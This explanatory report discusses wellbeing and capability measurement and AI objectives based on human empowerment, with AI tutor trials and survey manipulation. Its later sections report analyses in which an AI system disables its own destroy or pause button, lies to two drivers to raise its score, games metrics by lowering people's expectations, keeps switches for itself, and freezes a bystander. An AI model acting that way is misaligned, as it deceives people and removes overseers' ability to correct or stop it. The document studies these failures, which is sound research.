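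The best causal evidence so far comes from a randomised experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and blocked their access to AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. People in this group also met more people in person, but they didn't work longer hours. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

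Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. An agency that tracked only those outcomes would have missed the change in loneliness, though loneliness may take longer than two weeks to affect them. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the 625 people answered that survey. Participants also knew which group they were in. They had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study excludes anyone who valued it more.

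Evidence from the workplace is more favourable to AI. In a representative survey of Korean workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found almost no correlation between the time people saved with AI and changes in their output. Workers who saved time tended to be more satisfied with their jobs even when their output was flat, perhaps because they could work at an easier pace. GDP would not capture any of this. The link between saved time and satisfaction is another correlation, though, and people who like their jobs may be quicker to find good uses for a new tool.

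### Strategic answers and managed surveys

Frey and Gallus accept that life satisfaction surveys work reasonably well when nothing depends on them. But they argue that the surveys would stop working once a government adopted a "National Happiness Index" as its goal.

Citizens would then have a reason to answer strategically. A left-wing voter under a right-wing government could report a 4 when she feels like a 7, to make the government look bad, and a government supporter could overstate his answer. Nobody can check whether they are lying, but a single false answer has very little effect. In a survey of 10,000 people, one person who lowers her answer by three points moves the average by 0.0003. The distortion becomes serious only if many people answer strategically and the false answers from opponents and supporters don't cancel out.

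Governments have more to gain from distorting the results and more ways to do it. They can influence the tone of media coverage before the survey. They can change the order of the questions; Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives lower when interviewers had just asked them about politics. They can leave out prisoners and include tourists, discard very low answers as insincere, or switch to a more flattering index. Frey and Gallus also describe selective follow-up, in which interviewers keep calling people who are likely to be happy and give up on the rest.

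Small changes of this kind have large effects on the total. Suppose a tenth of adults live in areas of high unemployment and average 5, while everyone else averages 7.5. The true average is 7.25. If interviewers make less effort to reach people in the high-unemployment areas, and those areas' share of the sample falls to a twentieth, the measured average rises to about 7.38. In a country of 50 million adults, this adds 6.25 million WELLBYs to the measured total, worth £81 billion a year at the Treasury's price. Statisticians can correct the error by weighting each area by its share of the adult population, but it is hard to correct if the people who don't answer are the unhappiest within every area.

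Frey and Gallus argue from incentives and don't document any government rigging a happiness index. Their examples involve deficits, unemployment and inflation, including Argentina's disputed price figures, so official economic statistics are open to abuse too. But outsiders can catch a false inflation rate by collecting prices in shops, whereas nobody can observe whether a stranger who answered 7 should have answered 6. An independent statistics office and rival private surveys would make manipulation harder. Frey and Gallus recommend publishing many indicators, since politicians will find it hard to fake them all consistently.

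Frey has also argued, with Alois Stutzer, that governments should not try to maximise happiness, even if nobody manipulates the figures. In their view, doing so treats citizens as passive subjects of a benevolent dictator, when they should be arguing with each other about what to do. Governments should secure conditions such as the rule of law, good schools and the chance of a job, and leave people to pursue happiness in their own ways. Officials could accept this and still use surveys to learn which conditions help.

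### Software that answers for people

Frey and Gallus assumed that people would fill in the questionnaires. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in PNAS that an AI respondent he had built passed 99.8 percent of the checks researchers use to catch bots and careless participants. He called the technology a potential existential threat to online survey research.

A few such respondents could shift the average. If the true average is 7 and software fills in one questionnaire in twenty, always answering 10, the measured average rises to 7.15. That 0.15-point increase is larger than the one the government got from selective follow-up. A foreign government or a political party could also use software this way.

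Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think the threat that software poses to surveys is overstated. They distinguish between people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, software that completes a questionnaire it is given, and software that joins a survey panel and takes part repeatedly without human help. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second. To do damage at scale, software would also have to build up a believable account history and avoid the patterns that panel companies look for across many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else can check his central results.

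PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and its authors posted it themselves. One of them works for Prolific, a company that supplies online survey participants, and another used to advise it. Their distinction is still good, and they are right that passing a set of checks doesn't show how many real surveys are contaminated. But better software is likely to overcome the obstacle they describe, which is keeping up a consistent identity for months, and undetectable respondents would leave no evidence of contamination. Statistics offices can partly protect themselves by choosing addresses at random and sending an interviewer. Researchers who rely on volunteers from online panels are more exposed, including Kaiser and Lepinteur, who used Prolific.

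### Raising the answers of real people

An optimizer could also raise the score by working on genuine respondents, who would then answer honestly. The simplest way is to improve their mood on the day. Frey and Gallus say that passing influences such as the weather cancel out across a large sample, which is true if interviews fall on random days. An optimizer that controlled the calendar could schedule them for sunny Saturdays, after tax refunds, or on the morning after the national team had won. An AI assistant could be especially kind to its user in the hour before she filled in the form. (AI developers who train systems on users' ratings have met a similar problem, which a later section covers.)

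The effect of lowering people's expectations would last longer. The woman whose life is worth 70 answers 7 when the best life she can imagine is worth 100. If an optimizer persuades her that nobody can hope for a life worth more than 80, she answers 8.75, and the Treasury's method credits the optimizer with a benefit of £22,750 a year, although nothing about how she lives has changed. A government could lower expectations by censoring films that show how people live abroad. An AI companion could do it more gently, by telling a clerk whenever she mentions a promotion that the job would probably make her miserable, or by showing her mostly people who are worse off than she is.

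This is hard to detect because it resembles things that help people. Therapists often encourage patients to drop impossible standards, and many religions teach contentment with little. If the clerk feels calmer and enjoys her evenings more, some of the increase in her score is real. Researchers would have to tell her what the companion had left out before they could ask whether she was still content.

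## Measuring what people are able to do and be

A clerk whose AI companion talks her out of wanting a promotion may honestly report that she is content. A researcher could also ask whether she would be able to get the better job and do it if she wanted it. Researchers use questions like this to evaluate people's lives under the capability approach, which the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced in a 1979 lecture. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later developed her own version, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, started from Aristotle's understanding of human flourishing.

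### What a bicycle lets someone do

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well fed, reading a letter or getting to work. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. In one of Sen's examples, a rich man who is fasting and a famine victim may eat equally little, so they have the same functioning, but only the rich man could choose to eat. Sen (1999), in *Development as Freedom*, defines capabilities as the freedoms a person has to lead "the kind of life he or she has reason to value". On this view, poverty is a lack of basic capabilities, and low income is only one of its causes.

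Sen set this out formally in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). In simplified notation,

b = f(x)

where x is the goods a person has, f is a way of using them, and b is what she ends up doing or being. If x is a bicycle, b might be getting to work on time. She can choose among the goods within her reach, X, and the ways of using them that are open to her, F. Her capability set Q contains every b she could achieve by combining the two:

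Q = { f(x), for any f in F and any x in X }

Conversion factors are whatever a person needs to turn a resource into an achievement, and they determine what F contains. For example, a woman with a bicycle can ride it to work only if she has learned to ride, the road is passable, and her neighbours don't harass women who cycle alone. In his 1979 lecture, Sen pointed out that people with the same goods can do different things with them because their health, body size, location and climate differ. A disabled person may need extra equipment just to get around.

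That lecture, *Equality of What?* (1979), criticised two popular answers to the question in its title. The philosopher John Rawls wanted to compare people by their share of "primary goods", such as income and basic liberties, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Sen replied that this ignores what the goods do for people. Utilitarians compared people by their happiness or satisfied desires, and Sen thought this could go wrong in a different way.

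### Getting used to too little

Sen imagined a disabled man who is as happy as anyone else, because he has a cheerful temperament or expects so little that a rainbow delights him. A government that considered only happiness would have no reason to help him, even though he can't get around. Sen later extended the argument to people who live with poverty or oppression for years. They may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wishing for what they can't have, because constant disappointment would be unbearable. Philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences.

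In a 2002 article in the British Medical Journal, Sen compared life expectancy with the illness people reported in health surveys across Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest but reported the most illness, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported the least. Keralans had better schools and clinics, so they were probably more likely to recognise an illness and to think it could be treated. A government that assigned doctors according to reported illness would have favoured Kerala over Bihar, where the need was greater.

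These were reports of illness, though, and life satisfaction may behave differently. Adaptation is clearly incomplete, since unemployed people still report lower satisfaction than others. Satisfaction surveys can therefore still be useful, but the argument gives a reason to check them against something else, especially where people have been deprived for a long time or where someone has an interest in keeping their hopes low.

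### Free access is not yet ability

The capability approach suits an economy of cheap goods because it separates the goods a person can obtain (X) from the ways that person can use them (F). When a good becomes free, everyone can obtain it, but their ability to use it may not change. People who differed mainly in what they could afford will then differ mainly in what they can do with the same good.

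Schooling in Sierra Leone is an example from before chatbots. In 2018 the government began allocating more than a fifth of its budget to abolishing school fees. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that enrolment surged but learning did not readily improve, partly because qualified teachers were scarce. Fewer than two thirds of students finish junior secondary school.

Google and its partner Fab AI then tested an AI tutor there, with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. They randomly chose half the classes in each school and grade to use Google's Gemini in half their lessons for eight weeks, with students working in pairs. Scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was evaluating its own product, although an outside firm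 wrote and scored the tests.

Students who were already good at maths gained the most. Google's estimates imply that

gain = 0.25 + 0.195 × z

where z is a student's maths score before the trial, in standard deviations above or below average. A student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and a student one below gained about 0.06. Google suspects that reading is among the barriers for weaker students, but its own data show no sign that better readers gained more. Prior knowledge of maths acted as a conversion factor, so the same free tutor widened the gap between students.

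The students also got more than a free app. Each pair shared a device, and a monitor at each school kept the devices charged. Teachers had a day of training, planned the lessons, and led a class discussion after each session with Gemini. (Teachers of the other classes had the same training.) The trial measured the tutor together with many of the things students needed to use it.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied an AI tutor that students had to ask for help. For two years, randomly chosen grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy in their remedial maths sessions, where students could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as one would expect from Khan Academy practice without AI.

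In the second year, 96 percent of students messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and many of the rest were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open by default, and usage did not detectably change. Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that students often struggled to formulate the questions such a tutor requires. Access to a tutor does not make students able to use it if they can't say what confuses them.

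The worst result came from a University of Maryland trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 students (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*). Fifteen of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses, Liu and colleagues estimated a gap of 0.29, with less statistical certainty. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

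However, only about 15 percent of the students with access used the assistant, according to Palmer (2026) in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. If these students accounted for the whole effect, each would have lost about 0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1 percent of the class. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that large effects from so little use are implausible, and adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering outright. With 15 instructors in each group, differences in teaching or grading could account for some of the gap. The trial is good evidence that many students won't use an AI tutor when they have access to one, but weak evidence that AI tutors harm students.

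| Trial | Use of the tutor | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 69% of students used it for at least 12 hours | +0.26 in maths |
| Tennessee | 96% tried it; the median student used it in 17% of sessions with a mistake | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in maths |
| Maryland | About 15% used it at least once | −0.37 in final grades |

A statistician who recorded only whether students had access to an AI tutor would give all three groups the same perfect score.

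Other trials suggest that the setting matters a great deal. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly by supervised pen-and-paper exams, when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. In *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half the primary school pupils given an AI reading tutor to use by themselves never opened it, although their schools had set time aside. Barshay also describes Goblins, a maths tutor in Arizona that can talk with students aloud and understands Spanish and six other languages. About half of the 6,000 students solved at least two problems a week with it. Jing Liu, who studied both Goblins and the Maryland assistant, thinks speech helped Goblins reach English learners and students with disabilities. The Arizona study wasn't randomised, so it can't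 show that Goblins improved students' maths.

Measured ability also depends on whether people are tested with the tools they use. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version that only gave guidance avoided the harm. Researchers would have recorded a gain in ability if they had tested the students with the chatbot, and a loss if they had tested them without it. Which test is right depends on whether the students will always have the tool and whether they would be in trouble without it.

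### Counting who is deprived of what

Governments need to turn many such abilities into figures they can track. The best-known method is probably the one that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster published in 2011. It starts with each person or household, whereas the Human Development Index, covered in a later section, combines national averages. The United Nations Development Programme and an Oxford research centre use the method for the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which has ten indicators of health, education and living standards.

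Suppose a town has ten residents and four equally important indicators: whether a person can read, gets enough to eat, has clean water nearby, and has a phone. An official counts how many of the four each resident lacks. The town sets a threshold of two, so anyone who lacks two or more counts as poor. Four residents are poor, lacking 2, 2, 3 and 4 things. The other six lack at most one, and the measure excludes those deprivations.

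The index multiplies the share of residents who are poor by the average share of indicators that poor residents lack. Four of the ten residents are poor, a share of 0.4. Together they lack 11 of a possible 16 things, or 0.6875, so the index is 0.4 × 0.6875 = 0.275. This improves on counting the poor because if the poorest resident learned to read but still lacked the other three things, the index would fall while the count stayed at four.

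An optimizer scored on the index would move people across the threshold in the cheapest way. Suppose Ana and Ben each lack two things, one of which is a phone. If the optimizer buys each of them a phone, they no longer count as poor. The table compares this with spending the same effort on Carla and Dev, who lack three and four things respectively.

| | At first | Help Ana and Ben | Help Carla and Dev |
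|---|---|---|---|
| Things Ana lacks | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Things Ben lacks | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Things Carla lacks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Things Dev lacks | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Share of residents who are poor | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average share of things they lack | 0.6875 | 0.875 | 0.5625 |
| Index | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.225 |

Two people gain one thing each in either case, but the index falls by 0.1 when the optimizer helps Ana and Ben and by only 0.05 when it helps the two worst off. Ana and Ben each still lack something, perhaps clean water, but the method stops counting that deprivation once they cross the threshold. Each phone they receive therefore removes two deprivations from the index, although it ends only one.

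The town could lower the threshold to one, so that every deprivation counted and the optimizer gained nothing extra by moving people across a line. It would still choose phones over literacy, because phones are cheaper and count the same. It would also help to publish more figures, such as the share of residents who lack three or more things, which stays at 20 percent if the optimizer helps Ana and Ben but falls to 10 percent if it helps Carla and Dev.

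The global index also has indicators that are cheap to satisfy. It counts a household as deprived of assets if it has no car or truck and owns no more than one item from a list that includes a radio, a telephone, a bicycle and a refrigerator. A household with only a phone would no longer count as deprived of assets if somebody gave it a radio. The indicator has a small weight, but if the household's deprivation score was just over the poverty threshold, the radio would be enough to stop it being counted as poor.

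### Options that exist only on paper

Most of these indicators record what people have or have achieved. An agency could try to measure freedom itself by recording which options people have, but an optimizer can create options that nobody is able to use. The council that closed its staffed counters could give every resident a login for its chatbot and report that everyone has access to advice, including residents who can't read or who speak none of the chatbot's languages. A benefits office could give everyone the right to appeal a decision but set a deadline of one hour, which is too short to prepare an appeal.

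Automation could unintentionally make a right useless in practice. Nussbaum argues that every government should secure, among other things, the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. If machines did nearly all paid work, almost nobody could use that right, even if everyone still had it.

Other options are open to each person but not to everyone at once. Suppose the town next door has one human adviser left, who can see 50 people a week, and 1,000 residents who can each book an appointment. If few of them usually want one, all 1,000 can truthfully tell a survey that they could see an adviser this week. If a faulty chatbot sent them all to her at once, 950 would not get an appointment that week.

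Counting options would make things worse, because an optimizer could raise the count by adding ten nearly identical chatbots, which would barely increase people's freedom. Sen pointed out that a choice among three terrible options gives a person less freedom than a choice among three good ones. It would be better to ask a random sample of residents to do something specific, such as contest a parking fine, and record how many succeed. An optimizer would then have to make the service work, at least for the tasks that auditors might choose.

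### Seeing what people could have done

Such tests are expensive, and for many capabilities they are impossible. Researchers cannot, for example, make a random sample of nurses become lawyers to find out whether they could. Surveys and administrative records mostly show what people did, so critics doubt that anyone can measure capabilities.

The difference between being unable to do something and choosing not to do it matters less when measuring basic needs. Nearly everyone who can get enough food eats it, so malnutrition is good evidence of a missing capability, and researchers can ask about fasting or dieting to identify the exceptions. The difference matters more for a service like the Tennessee tutor. Some students may have sent no messages because they couldn't put their confusion into words, while others could have asked for help but didn't want to. In the capability approach, only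 the first group lacks a freedom, but researchers can't tell the two groups apart from the message logs.

Experiments can partly separate unwillingness to use a tutor from inability to benefit from it. In one class in the same Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and his co-authors randomly varied whether students had to use an AI tutor after a mistake. Students with AI help did better on the next question, but the effects on a short test a week later were small and uncertain. If students learn a lot once they have to use a tutor, they were able to benefit from it all along, but if they learn little, they lacked more than the willingness to use it.

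### Who writes the list

Someone had to choose the town's four indicators, and another town might have chosen safety and free time. Nussbaum thinks philosophers should propose a list. Hers, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), has ten entries: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that governments should bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, and that more of one can't make up for too little of another. She leaves the list open to revision and expects each country to work out the details.

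Sen declines to write a list of capabilities. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), he accepts lists drawn up for a particular purpose but opposes a single fixed list that theorists settle without public discussion. People's priorities differ between places and change over time, and he thinks debating them in public helps a society work out what it values.

Sen's position is easier to defend for a parliament than for a software agent, which can't compare two budgets until someone has given it indicators and weights. If nobody debates the list, a programmer will end up choosing it. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes judging AI systems by physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. This list overlaps with Nussbaum's but leaves out play and adds a spiritual dimension. Ruan and her colleagues want the public to help specify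 it, and they want safeguards so that gains in one dimension can't hide losses in another. The list isn't offered as a ready-made goal for an AI system to pursue, unlike some of the formulas for human power in the next section.

### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who writes a list of capabilities is to some extent telling people what is good for them. The economist Robert Sugden has objected to Sen's phrase "reason to value" because it lets others decide which of a person's wishes have good reasons behind them. The argument from adaptation goes further, since it lets a researcher conclude that a woman is wrong when she says she is content.

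Sen and Nussbaum can reply that the approach is less intrusive than it sounds, because it aims to give people options and let them choose. A woman who could train as an engineer but prefers to run her family's farm counts as no worse off than an engineer. Nussbaum makes exceptions mainly for children, who have to go to school because they will need what they learn there to have choices as adults.

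This reply works only if governments measure options. In practice, most measure achievements, which are easier to observe. An official whose score depends on the number of women engineers has a reason to push the farmer into engineering. An AI assistant with the same target could do so without ordering her, by telling her every day that she is wasting her talents.

Anyone who claims that a contented person has merely adapted should also have to produce evidence, such as showing that people in her position usually choose differently after a real chance to try the alternative. If most of them try it and go back to their old lives, they probably knew what they wanted.

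## Human power as a goal for AI systems

Some AI researchers want AI systems to pursue a score based on people's ability to reach goals they might have, added up over many possible goals and many people. The AI system would not have to guess what anyone wants at the moment. Whether a contented clerk has merely adapted to her circumstances would matter less, because the score would also count her ability to reach goals she has given up. For example, an AI companion scored on her chance of getting a promotion if she tried for it would not raise its score by talking her out of wanting one.

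### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the most that an agent's actions can influence its later situation. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the definition as a formula, which in simplified notation is

empowerment = max I(actions; later state)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much we would learn about the later state by finding out which actions the agent took. The "max" means the agent chooses among its actions in whatever way makes I largest. The unit is the bit. One bit is a choice between two outcomes, and each further bit doubles the number of outcomes. A woman in a room with four buttons that each open a door to a different room has 2 bits of empowerment, but she has none if all four buttons open the same door.

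This definition doesn't account for whether she can use her options. A thousand unlabelled buttons would give her almost 10 bits, even if she didn't know which one opened the door she needed. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a related objection, that a loss of empowerment doesn't show which of her own aims a person can still achieve.

### From one goal to everyone's power

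Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead and credit Sen's capability approach as an inspiration. For each of many goals a person could have, their AI system estimates C, the chance that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, given the system's predictions of how she and everyone else will behave. It also discounts for delay, so at 1 percent per step, a goal she is certain to reach in ten steps counts as 0.90.

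Her power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where Σ adds up all her possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a reliability parameter. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions they want power to meet, such as that adding an unreachable goal should change nothing. They argue for setting ζ to 2. If she can attain any of eight goals for sure, each counts as 1, and her power is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If she has only even odds of attaining each, each counts as (½)² = ¼, the eight add up to 2, and her power is 1 bit. An AI system with this score would rather give her two certain options than four coin tosses.

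The total across people is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where ξ (xi) says how much inequality matters. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each score −log₂(⅛ + ⅛) = 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, they still have six bits between them, but the total is −log₂(1/32 + ½) ≈ 0.91. However much power the stronger one gained, the total could never reach 1 while the weaker one had a single bit.

Heitzig and Potham want the formula to protect a person's last remaining choice. With ξ = 1, no gain in power for one other person who also had 1 bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit, but gains for two such people can. If three people have 1 bit each, the total is about −0.58. Reducing one of them to zero and raising the other two to 3 bits increases the total to −0.32. Protecting one person's last choice against the gains of a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

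The AI system then looks ahead:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^t 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

This adds up the totals for all future moments t, with later ones weighted less by the discount factor γ, and averages (E) over possible futures. The parameters η and ρ set how strongly the score penalizes fluctuations and uncertainty. If both are 1 and nothing is discounted, two years that each total 2 together score 1, while a year at 3 followed by a year at 1 scores 0.68.

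Finally, the AI system chooses an action at random, with better odds for actions that lead to a higher L. The odds are proportional to the expected value of 2^(−L), raised to the power −β. Suppose β = 5 and the system can give two people either 3 bits each or 5 bits and 1 bit, with no later consequences. It would choose the equal split about 98 percent of the time. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximization because their formula probably leaves out something important about power, and a perfect maximizer would exploit that omission.

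It is hard to find a value of β that works for both small and large decisions. Suppose the same two people live in a town with 1,000 others who have 3 bits each. The choice would make so little difference to the total that the AI system would pick the equal split barely more than half the time. It would need a β of about 1,700 to be as reliable as before. But with a β that large, it would almost always take the highest-scoring action in any decision that affected the whole town, and those are the decisions where a mistake in the formula would do the most damage.

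### Good behaviour from one objective

The proposal is attractive mainly because developers might not need separate rules for caution, fairness and obedience. Heitzig and Potham argue that pursuing L would itself give an AI system reasons for all three.

For example, it would sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, and each step of delay discounts her chance of success by 1 percent. If the AI system obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once, the chance rises to 0.96, and a second request would lower it slightly because of the delay. Asking before an irreversible action also gives her a little longer to change her mind. A system that maximized Klyubin's empowerment would gain nothing by asking, because the measure does not account for human error.

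For the same reason, it would avoid overwhelming people with options. In Heitzig and Potham's model of a person who chooses well but imperfectly, the best number of options is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how well she chooses. With b = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is about 19. With 19 options, she would pick the one she wanted 53 percent of the time and have 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, she would pick it only 17 percent of the time, and her power would fall to 1.5 bits.

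The AI system would also usually share resources equally, because two people with 3 bits of power each score more than one with 5 and one with 1. The exception is a resource that does little good in small amounts. If half a dose of a medicine does nothing, the system would give one patient the full dose, which seems right. Heitzig and Potham also expect the system to commit publicly to how it will respond to commands, since people can plan better when they know what a command will do.

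The argument is weaker when applied to accepting correction. Heitzig and Potham analyse an AI system that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most parameter values it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help permanently. It usually leaves the pause button working, but this depends on how much people need the system's help. If a person's power (counted here in goals, not bits) is 100 with its help and 90 without, the system keeps the pause button as long as it expects her to press it less than about one time in eleven. By the same equations, if her power would be only 10 without its help, the limit is about one time in 800. People who had automated most of their work would be closer to the second case, so the system would be more likely to disable its pause button as people came to depend on it more.

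Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI system assume that it might break down at any moment, which would give it a reason to keep people able to manage without it. They do not examine how this assumption would affect the pause button.

### What experiments have tested

The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves estimation at scale and empirical tests to a companion paper. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the formula with a simulated robot and a simulated human in a gridworld, a small map made of squares. A locked door stood between the human and the square she wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, and its score treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of her way. This shows that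 the score can produce helpful behaviour without information about what the person wants. Because the map had only one human, the experiment couldn't test how the formula deals with inequality.

Ellis and colleagues tested a related idea with 18 programmers. They trained a coding assistant to write the predictable part of a program and stop where a language model could no longer guess what the programmer would write next, leaving that decision to her. The programmers preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often, although it made 38 percent fewer. The result supports leaving important decisions to people, but the study used predictability as a stand-in for power and did not measure what the programmers could achieve.

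AI systems that increase their own power are also improving. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes agents trained to seek situations from which they could carry out many different skills. In the computer game Crafter, this led an agent to build a house. So far the technique has been used only to empower AI agents, but it might one day help to estimate human power too.

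### Helping one person at another's expense

Most research on empowerment assumes that an AI system helps one person who is alone. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. On five-by-five grids, a user and a bystander each walked to their own goal while an assistant moved boxes that could block their way. Yang and colleagues trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if she had less influence over where she ended up than she would have with an assistant that acted at random.

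The table shows the share of maps on which this happened, with 100 maps in each row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Harming the bystander was not the assistant's goal. In one case it stopped on the square she was trying to reach. In another, boxes trapped her in a corner, and it left them there because freeing her did nothing for the user. The 96 percent figure comes from the assistant that inferred goals, which froze the bystander whenever she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated her movements as interference. The other assistant had less reason to freeze her because it assumed she would move at random.

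These percentages show that an assistant can take power from one person while increasing another's, even if it is trying only to help. They don't measure how often real assistants would harm bystanders, since the maps were tiny and boxes could easily block the way.

The obvious remedy is to count everyone's power, and Yang and colleagues tried a simple version by training an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. On 106 maps where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached her goals less often with the new assistant.

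A sum rates 5 bits and 1 bit the same as 3 and 3. Heitzig and Potham's total rates the unequal split lower, so it would probably protect bystanders better, but the experiment did not test it. The user would still be worse off, and might prefer to buy an assistant that ignored strangers. An assistant would also have to know who its actions affect and what those people can do. Yang and colleagues doubt this is realistic with many bystanders.

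### Eight jobs or sixteen wallpapers

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives every goal the same weight. A woman who can choose among eight jobs but has no choice of wallpaper has 3 bits of power. If she has no choice of job but can choose among sixteen wallpapers, she has 4 bits. An AI system could therefore take away her choice of job and still raise her measured power by giving her more wallpapers to choose from.

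Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can be distorted or manipulated, because some goals have many more variations than others. They suggest avoiding a separate list by treating every possible state of the world as a goal. But the AI system's model of the world would then determine which states count as different. If the model included a thousand shades of wallpaper and only two states of health, wallpaper would still count for far more than health.

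They also consider weighting goals by how likely people are to have them, which the AI system could learn over time. That would probably solve the wallpaper problem, since few people care about the difference between two shades of beige, but it would bring back the problem of the clerk. If the weights depended on what she wanted, a companion that talked her out of a promotion would reduce the weight on promotion, and could then block her promotion without lowering its own score much. Weights based on what people in general want would be harder for one companion to shift, but not for an AI system that talked to millions of people.

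### An AI system that marks its own work

The AI system estimates the chance C from its own model of how people behave. When the council closed its staffed counters and offered a chatbot, an AI system might have assumed that residents could use it for eight kinds of request without fail, and credited each resident with 3 bits. If they actually succeeded half the time, they had 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, which they call "wishful thinking". Auditors who tested a sample of residents would find the error, but they could not test this for goals that nobody has yet tried to reach.

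Even with an accurate model, the AI system may gain by deceiving people. In an example adapted from the 2025 paper, two drivers meet at a narrow bridge. If both push on, each has a 1 in 6 chance of getting across in time. If only one pushes on, that driver is certain to make it and the other has a 1 in 3 chance. If both give way, each has a 3 in 4 chance. When they know each other's plans, one of them pushes on, and with one goal each the score is about −3.3. But if the AI system falsely tells each driver that the other will push on, both give way and the score rises to −1.8. An AI system that lied whenever this raised its score would soon be hard to trust, even though this lie may seem justified because it makes the outcome fairer. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the AI system expects them to do.

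The score also leaves out the AI system's own power. In another example, a robot opens boxes of switches, most of which only robots can read. It gives people the switches they can use and keeps the rest, so people gain power but the robot gains more. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is a problem if people lose nothing. It would become a problem if a later version of the robot had a different goal.

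Some people also want to give up options. Heitzig and Potham discuss a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. Using the figures in their example, the AI system would let her have the pill only if the chance of her taking it at any step was below about one in a million. Most people would approve of that restriction, but the same reasoning could lead the system to override someone's carefully considered but irreversible choice. Stephen Zhao, in a comment on an online forum, raises the case of someone who wants to die and is prevented from doing so. He argues that maximizing human empowerment is unsafe unless the AI system also gives weight to what people want.

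### Births, deaths and short futures

Heitzig and Potham require that adding a person with unlimited power leave the total unchanged. Their formula has the strange effect that adding anyone with less power lowers the total.

| Case | Power, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 3, 3 | 2 |
| A third is born and grows up to have 3 bits | 3, 3, 3 | 1.42 |
| One of the two dies and no longer counts | 3 | 3 |
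| One of the two dies and still counts, with no power | 3, 0 | −0.17 |

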